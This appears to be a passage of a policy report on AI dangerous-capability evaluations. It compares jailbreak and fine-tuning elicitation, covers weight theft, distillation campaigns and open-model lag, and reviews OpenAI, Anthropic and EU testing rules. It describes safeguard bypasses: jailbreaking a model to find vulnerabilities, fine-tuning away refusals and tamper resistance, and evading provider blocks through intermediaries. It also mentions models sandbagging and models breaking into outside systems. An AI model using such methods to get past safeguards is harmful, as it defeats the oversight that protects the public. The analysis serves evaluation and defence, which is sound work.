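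The test should be more informative if evaluators give the same training to a comparison model that lacks the relevant knowledge, such as one whose developer removed the relevant texts from its original training data. If this model improves from 5 tasks to 9 while the tested model improves from 35 to 61, the evaluators' data probably accounts for only a small part of the tested model's 26-task gain. If the comparison model improves from 5 to 30, the data could account for nearly all of that gain. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker model may also learn more slowly.

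A capability can be dangerous even if fine-tuning taught it to the model rather than revealing it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous data out before training. The filtering worked, but it would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. A model trained without the data has little hidden capability to reveal, so an attacker who restored the capability would probably be teaching it, but the resulting model would be just as dangerous.

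The risk from anyone who can fine-tune a model depends on whether they can obtain the data and computing power. Many people can get public papers and a few hundred dollars of computing, but few can get years of unpublished laboratory results. Evaluators who used such unpublished results should not present their score as an estimate for an ordinary customer or a typical thief.

Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters most for users who cannot fine-tune the model. If fine-tuning revealed the ability, a prompt might reveal it too, and an API user may eventually find that prompt. If fine-tuning taught the ability, the user would need the same information the evaluators had and would have to supply it some other way, such as by pasting it into the prompt.

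### The same model in different hands

Even a score that an attacker could match may overstate the harm they could do. A CSIS analysis by Carter Musheno describes the path to harm as a ladder with "gates". Each gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. A model is dangerous to the extent that it weakens a real constraint on reaching a gate.

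Studies in the life sciences show that a test score can be a poor measure of real-world harm. Musheno cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage laboratory task. The institute's own trends report is more worrying, because in its internal studies novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this might partly reflect more determined people using the model more.

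Musheno describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 viable viruses. The work required expert staff, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening. A novice with the same models would still lack nearly everything else, but a well-equipped laboratory might gain a good deal from them.

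The gap is even wider for nuclear weapons, because no model can supply enriched uranium or a place to process it. AI might still help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. The gap is much smaller in cybersecurity, because an attacker can do most of the work on a computer and the model can do much of it for them.

The ladder is an analogy and cannot be used to calculate these distances, but it shows a flaw in the company's complaint. A novice without a laboratory is far from causing harm whether the model scores 12 or 61. Much of the overstatement in that case comes from assuming that success on a test means success in the world, and people can make the same mistake with a black-box score.

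Both kinds of score can also overstate risk when an attacker has other ways to get the same help. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this by giving its lowest rating to any jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than the tools they already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before any other tool would have been dangerous, but today every scanner detects it, so the same ability would give an attacker no extra help.

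If one model refuses to help, an attacker can switch to a weakly protected competitor, and FAR.AI's figures suggest that this may cost very little. Jailbreaking the better-protected model then adds risk only to the extent that it is more capable than the competitor.

### What false alarms cost

A score that overstates risk can lead a company or government to hold back a model that would have done little harm. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests how disruptive withholding a model can be, although it was not prompted by a deep-access test. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned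 on 1 July.

Anthropic's tests found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks over a capability already widely available. But Hall's count of 11 working jailbreaks suggests the government's wider concern about the safeguards had some basis. Anthropic's fix blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

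Overstating risk can also block legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, because its assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to do harm. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, but Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. The assessments may have been correct, but if a high capability score is misleading, it is hard to justify what researchers lose when a company acts on it.

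The effect on trust is more speculative. If evaluators repeatedly announce dangerous capabilities that no user can reach, officials may take the next warning less seriously, even if it is correct. Secrecy can cause a similar loss of trust. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had placed hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI. Critics included safety experts who usually agree with the company, and Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. That dispute was about concealment rather than exaggerated risk, so it is only indirect evidence.

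False alarms can still be worth their cost. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to severe harm, L the cost of that harm and C the cost of holding back a safe model. Holding the model back is the better choice if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the false alarm, the company should withhold the model whenever the probability of harm is above about 1%. If the true probability is 5%, a modest overstatement makes no difference, because the company should withhold the model anyway. But if the company concludes from a fine-tuned model's score that the probability is 3% when it is really 0.3%, it will withhold a model that it should have released.

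### When the charge of overstatement holds

The outcome of a dispute like this often depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. If a regulator presumes the product is safe, the evaluators have to show that some attacker could get close to 61, and the company has little reason to help them. If the regulator presumes it is unsafe, the company has to produce evidence about its safeguards, its fine-tuning services and its security.

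On current evidence, the company's claim of overstatement is much stronger for the score of 61 than for the score of 35. If the evaluators' training taught the model new skills from data that API users could not obtain or paste into a prompt, the higher score overstates what those users can do. It may still be a good estimate of what could be done by a fine-tuning customer with similar data, or by someone who stole the model's weights.

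The score of 35 is harder to dismiss, because a good jailbreak can bring a protected model close to the performance of an unprotected one. The score overstates the risk from ordinary accounts only if that model's safeguards in that domain have held against testers at least as able and persistent as the likely attackers. The best-defended models come closest to meeting this condition for biological misuse. For cybersecurity, the UK institute succeeded in every round against GPT-5.6, so it is hard to argue that the score overstates that model's risk, even after allowing for the testers' privileged view of its safeguards.

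## Do black-box results understate the risk after theft or open release?

A company that accuses its evaluators of overstating risk is assuming that its weights will stay secure. If someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them, the score of 12 in the invented case becomes nearly useless, because it describes a model protected by filters and monitoring that the attacker no longer faces. The helpful-only score of 35 is a better guide, and it is also a black-box result. It understates the risk only if the attacker can get more out of the model by changing it, as the evaluators did when they fine-tuned it and reached 61.

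### What changes once an attacker has the weights

Refusal training is the only one of the usual safeguards that comes with the weights, and fine-tuning may quickly remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. It adds that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost very little. An evaluator who stops after 100 steps therefore works under a limit that the attacker doesn't have.

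The attacker can also wait for better methods, while the developer cannot recall the weights. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Z.ai could not withdraw the model after that, whatever it had measured at the time. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at costs of around $1,000.

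### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The clearest test matched to this threat comes from OpenAI, which released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. They point out that developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Those rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker will modify it.

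The imagined attacker has technical expertise, strong reinforcement-learning infrastructure, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They can collect training data about the harmful task but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To play this role, OpenAI's researchers used the company's own reinforcement-learning system, which few real attackers could match. They worked on the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

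The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model's scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

#### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved scores on biological risk tests. They combined public biology datasets with internal ones, including material on hands-on laboratory knowledge. Early experiments showed the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

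The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on four tests. Some of the expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people usually gain in a laboratory | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (most common expert answer) | Between the two |
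| ProtocolQA | Errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts.

The extra training mattered less than this contrast suggests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. An evaluator without access to the weights could probably have found much of the same capability by using a helpful-only model with a web browser. This evidence suggests that a black-box test can badly understate what a downloader could do if safeguards are on, but may come fairly close to measuring it if they are off and the model has good tools.

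#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and held out a harder, professional-level set for the final test. Training raised the model's score on that set slightly, but within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, where an attack takes a sequence of steps, and no model broke into any of them without hints.

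This training probably had little effect because the cybersecurity tasks lacked the obstacles that limited the model in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and sticking with a promising approach for long enough, which OpenAI had already trained extensively. Other methods, including training on successful solutions and choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

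Repeated attempts were more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 tries at each. Only an attacker who can retry freely would benefit.

#### The decision to release

The researchers compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests and found that the two models performed similarly on average.

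OpenAI also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but its lead was often small or within the margin of error. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after fine-tuning, and the company released it.

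#### How far to trust the result

The study's result is strictly a lower bound, although OpenAI calls it a worst case. OpenAI acknowledges that better tools or elicitation could substantially raise the cybersecurity scores. The study's training data included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and the researchers used fairly simple tools. They did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone with the weights can try all of these changes, as well as methods that researchers have developed since August 2025.

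OpenAI also designed the test, ran most of it and had an interest in releasing the model. It asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, giving them an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. It did not adopt an urgent recommendation to let the model make several attempts in all the tests and keep the best one. OpenAI expected little further gain from this. It may have been right, but an independent evaluator should be able to check such judgements.

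The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This makes the study's conclusion about added risk more cautious, because the underestimate exaggerates any lead gpt-oss had. But the study did not measure the absolute danger of the rival models.

Despite these faults, the study estimates what someone could do with an open model after downloading it, which refusal rates cannot show. If a developer reports only refusal rates for one of the open models of late 2026, which are far more capable than gpt-oss, readers still know very little about what someone could do with it.

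### Can a developer leave less to recover?

Tampering works so well partly because most safety training hides knowledge without removing it. Che and colleagues recovered hidden biology knowledge from nearly every kind of model they attacked. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. Stephen Casper also co-wrote this paper, with others at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI.

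The researchers used a two-stage filter to remove hazardous biology from a large collection of training text. The first stage searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those that contained enough of them to need further checks. More than 90% of documents did not. A small language model then read the flagged documents and judged which to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

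The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

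An evaluator should therefore ask why a model scores badly on a dangerous topic. If its developer suppressed the knowledge after training, a black-box test may greatly understate the risk. If the model never learned the material, black-box and white-box scores should be much closer, at least until an attacker finds good training data, which may be hard to get. The dataset used in the attacks belongs to a set of benchmarks and training texts that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might cost more and require rarer expertise.

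But an attacker does not always need to put the knowledge back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models could use the abstracts about as well as the unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models mostly stopped this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They note that a model adds less in such cases, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. The model may add more if the person cannot understand the document without help.

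Filtering also has to be thorough. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this cut. The models that resisted tampering were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. A larger model might be able to work out what the filter removed by using the ordinary biology left in its training data.

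### How likely is theft?

Developers choose when to publish weights, so they know when they need to test for the risks of release. Theft is harder to plan for, and the evidence about its likelihood is mostly expert judgement. For example, RAND's 38 kinds of attack are ways someone could steal weights, not recorded thefts. A count of public cases would probably be too low, because victims may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it.

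In one well-documented case, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the model with approved researchers. The case shows how quickly one careless or disloyal recipient can turn limited access into an open release, but it is weak evidence of how well a company can defend a model it has never shared.

A developer can still use a rough probability of theft. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance each year and expects the model to be worth stealing for three years. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With an annual chance of 1%, it is about 3%. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between these figures, but both are high enough to matter if the stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe.

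### Getting weights without stealing them

An API user can get weights of their own through distillation, by collecting a closed model's answers to many prompts and training another model to imitate them. The new model has different weights from the original and is usually weaker, but its owner controls it completely.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling other companies' AI models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), alleges that the six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

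According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and services that combine many models. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Some tried to extract the models' written reasoning as well as their answers, and checked the quality of what they received in case the provider had tampered with it.

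Anthropic had already said in February that three of the six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so a provider that watches accounts one at a time could miss such a campaign.

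China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to how the companies used it.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It states that the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot would have had to work very fast. Neither point disproves the main accusation, which Anthropic's figures partly support. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation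 is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, but the number of requests does not show how much the new models learned from the answers.

Most of the abilities the agencies list are commercial, such as legal work, writing, mathematics and software engineering. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop someone from copying a model's skill at coding or reasoning. After transferring that skill to a model they control, they can remove its refusals and fine-tune it for a harmful task. A closed model's black-box score may therefore understate what its users can eventually build from it, even if its weights stay secure. This is a bigger concern for cyberattacks, which rely heavily on coding and on working through long tasks, than for harms that depend on rare facts the original model refuses to provide.

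The US government has been trying to stop these campaigns since at least April, when the White House made similar accusations in a memo. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In the September advisory, the government asks American companies to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

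### Would the attacker gain much?

Even if white-box access greatly increases what a model can do, an attacker might be unable to use that access or have little need for it.

The hardware needed to run a large model is an obstacle for some people. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes if each takes up four bits. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least ten to hold the weights, and more in practice because the model also needs working memory. This rules out nearly everyone with a home computer, but a group could still rent the chips, although renting may bring back some oversight. A thief also needs much less hardware than the developer, because one running copy may be enough to plan an attack, while the developer serves millions of customers at once.

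Limited hardware matters more for some uses than for others. Answering a few hundred questions about a laboratory procedure takes little computing, while searching thousands of programs for flaws takes a great deal. Fine-tuning is also expensive, and most amateurs could not afford anything like the budget OpenAI assumed. But only one person has to fine-tune a model and share it, and Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have "uncensored" versions that anyone can download.

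A second objection is that the states most able to steal a frontier model already employ the experts it would replace. This is reasonable as far as knowledge goes, but a stolen model could also let a state do more of what it already knows how to do. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced groups that use AI to remove bottlenecks and expand their operations. A state with 500 skilled hackers learns little from a model that is as good as one of them, but it could gain a lot from running 10,000 copies. Running that many takes a lot of hardware, which a state is more likely to have than a criminal group.

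The most important objection is that the attacker may already have a similar model. If fine-tuning lets a stolen model complete 61 tasks and the best open model complete 58, the theft adds only three tasks. Both models need the same treatment, because comparing the stolen model's fine-tuned score with the open model's score without fine-tuning will exaggerate what the thief gains.

### How far behind are the open models?

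The value of a stolen model thus depends heavily on how far ahead it is of the models anyone can download. Several groups measured this gap in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the cybersecurity version of a similar index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

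| Source | What it measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
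| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The true gap for dangerous capabilities may be towards the upper end of this range. Open models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because some developers train on public test questions or very similar material. The gap is also wider in cybersecurity than in general ability. All these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who took an unreleased model could gain a longer lead.

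The gap also changes over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The gap will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model.

Open models therefore only partly address the concern about theft. A thief with the best closed model would have a lead of perhaps three to ten months over someone using the best open one. That might not matter to a group whose project will take five years, since an equally good open model would probably appear long before the project ended. The lead could matter a lot in cybersecurity, where an attacker who finds a flaw months before the defenders do can exploit it straight away.

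A closed model's safeguards can keep a capability from the public only until open models catch up. If open models continue to follow at the pace in these figures, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly the abilities of today's best closed ones within a year, and probably sooner. Good safeguards on the closed model would still give defenders time to prepare.

For open releases, comparing each model only with its predecessors can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. The baseline can shift quickly. OpenAI's study at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing and were good enough that releasing gpt-oss no longer seemed to advance the state of the art by much. Suppose the best open model solves 50 dangerous tasks, the danger level is 80, and each new release solves three more than the last. Every developer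 could truthfully say that its model adds very little, yet the tenth release would reach the danger level. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

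## What do companies and regulators require, and what do evaluators get?

OpenAI followed its written policy when it fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted versions of matched access, since they aim to measure what a plausible attacker could get out of a model. But their policies describe that attacker in varying detail, and they promise outside evaluators much less than the EU's code of practice does.

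### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that tests for severe risks try to approximate everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from a model. Testers use the model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses the test questions, and the best available scaffolds (the software and tools built around a model). They then adjust the testing to the access they expect attackers to have. For example, they fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

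This is a cautious form of matched access. OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers are likely to achieve and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. It removes refusals even when it will sell the model only through an API. In the invented case, OpenAI's testers would report at least 35 for an API-only model and would try to reach 61 if OpenAI planned to publish the weights.

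OpenAI's framework is less clear about theft. Someone who steals a model can fine-tune it, just as someone who downloads an open model can. But the framework ties the depth of testing to "expected access", so how deeply OpenAI tests for this risk depends on whether it expects a theft. A company that trusts its security could follow this rule and never fine-tune a closed model on dangerous tasks.

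The framework also addresses access that actors gain after a model's release. If OpenAI starts selling fine-tuning for an existing model or publishes its weights, and the earlier assessment no longer fits, the company has to assess the model again. But if a model is below the "High" risk threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safeguards for its own fine-tuned or distilled versions of that model, unless it has reason to suspect a significant rise in capability.

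#### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code. It again describes one round of elicitation as a lower bound, but omits the earlier wording about the adversary and about fine-tuning. It also reports that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This precaution makes a weak test less dangerous, because failing to find the capability does not automatically clear the model.

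The new document did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

A larger change began in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its existing framework because its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its whole rulebook, but OpenAI said more mildly that it wanted an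 approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework.

The August changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during development, and do not change the rule on elicitation. OpenAI was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* on 1 September, when it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

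OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After an external release, it tries to prevent misuse and misaligned behaviour. Much of this newer work deals with the danger of models acting on their own, which matching an outside attacker's access does little to measure.

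### Anthropic

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, included numerical rules, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below a capability threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can quickly become outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise buffer. It later adopted a much more general policy.

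Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the first policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The finding is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought its tests were unlikely to have missed much. But any API user can apply both techniques, so for a time some of Anthropic's evaluations left out methods available to even the least privileged attacker.

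#### The 2025 version

Version 2.2, from May 2025, contains Anthropic's fullest public account of how to imitate an attacker. To treat a model as safely below a threshold, the company had to show that its researchers could not elicit sufficiently useful results when given enough resources to "extrapolate to realistic attackers". Testers had to assume that attackers could jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they had to test it without safety mechanisms that could hide its capabilities. They also had to consider how much scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts might help a realistic attacker.

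The policy also set a minimum, under which testers would fine-tune even a closed model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. In the hypothetical case, this training might raise the score to 35 or a little higher, but the policy did not guarantee the kind of training that produced the score of 61.

Anthropic wanted to know whether a model would reach a threshold through "widely accessible" improvements, which it defined as techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state with a private collection of software flaws would fall outside that description. Anthropic left some headroom in case someone stole the model, or modified it through one of the company's fine-tuning products, in the months after the test, but admitted that this headroom was very difficult to estimate.

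Under the policy, Anthropic would also run a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated advances in fine-tuning and other elicitation, even if the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good measure of how much those advances added.

Anthropic removed safeguards to measure capability, but matched the attacker's access when it tested the safeguards themselves. Red-teamers had to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently from the public product. According to a footnote, a model might never pass this test if Anthropic released the weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning.

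#### What the 2026 versions keep

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. In the new versions, Anthropic still considers product users, people who steal model weights and, at the highest threshold, insiders. But version 3.4 has no equivalent of the 2025 elicitation rules. It does not require tests of models without safety training or set a minimum for fine-tuning.

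Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and publishes its evidence in Risk Reports every three to six months. The four revisions since February changed capability thresholds, reporting and oversight, but did not restore the older rules.

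Anthropic may still test helpful-only models, but outsiders have to learn what it did from its reports, with no published minimum to compare them with. A flexible policy can keep up with new methods, but it also makes it easier for a company to do less without breaking a promise.

Anthropic has a new, more demanding goal of making its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. This goal applies Redwood Research's idea of a bounding adversary to safeguards. Anthropic can check its progress by comparing the two groups' results.

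### The EU's minimum

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, seems to require matched access. Companies that sign must "at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. They must also match how people are likely to use the model, including the tools and software around it. Appendix 3.4 seems closer to deepest access.

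Under Appendix 3.4, the testing team should have adequate access to the model, which may include its activations, gradients, raw outputs and chain of thought, as appropriate. It should also have the versions with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The company has to provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods.

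The two appendices are compatible because "at least" makes the attacker's ability a minimum. Suppose a company sells a model only through an API and the relevant attacker is a novice. Its testers might match the novice's ability with ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks. But Appendix 3.2 also requires the company to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risks of under-elicitation and deception by the model, and it names fine-tuning as one option. The company therefore can't limit its testing to what a novice could do.

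Appendix 3.4 does not require white-box access for every test. The words "as appropriate" allow evaluators to run a simple question set without gradients, while a team investigating sandbagging might have good reason to ask for activations. The company must also consider the security risks of deeper access and put suitable protections in place. The code does not define when access to internals becomes appropriate, so evaluators and the company that controls the model could disagree about this in good faith.

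The minimum also depends on which attackers the company includes in its scenarios. Matching their access is much easier if the company leaves out attackers who steal the model's weights. The code limits such omissions by requiring companies to consider weight theft and the removal of a model's guardrails as possible sources of risk. Under Appendix 3.3, tests of safeguards should also include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks, to the extent that the company relies on those safeguards to justify the risk.

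#### When outsiders have to take part

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

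To qualify for the first exception, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no other difference likely to make the new model materially more dangerous. The exception saves companies from repeating expensive work for a small update, but it could also remove the outside test that might have found a capability the benchmarks did not bring out.

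The table compares what the current documents offer to outsiders.

| Document | When outsiders take part | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | If OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing, and outside testing is "available and feasible" | Not specified |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | OpenAI "may" ask for their input | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Required for significantly redacted reports on the most capable models, or if Anthropic's oversight trust requests it | The Risk Report with minimal redactions; no model access specified |
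| EU code | Normally required, with two exceptions | Adequate access to the model, information, computing power and time |

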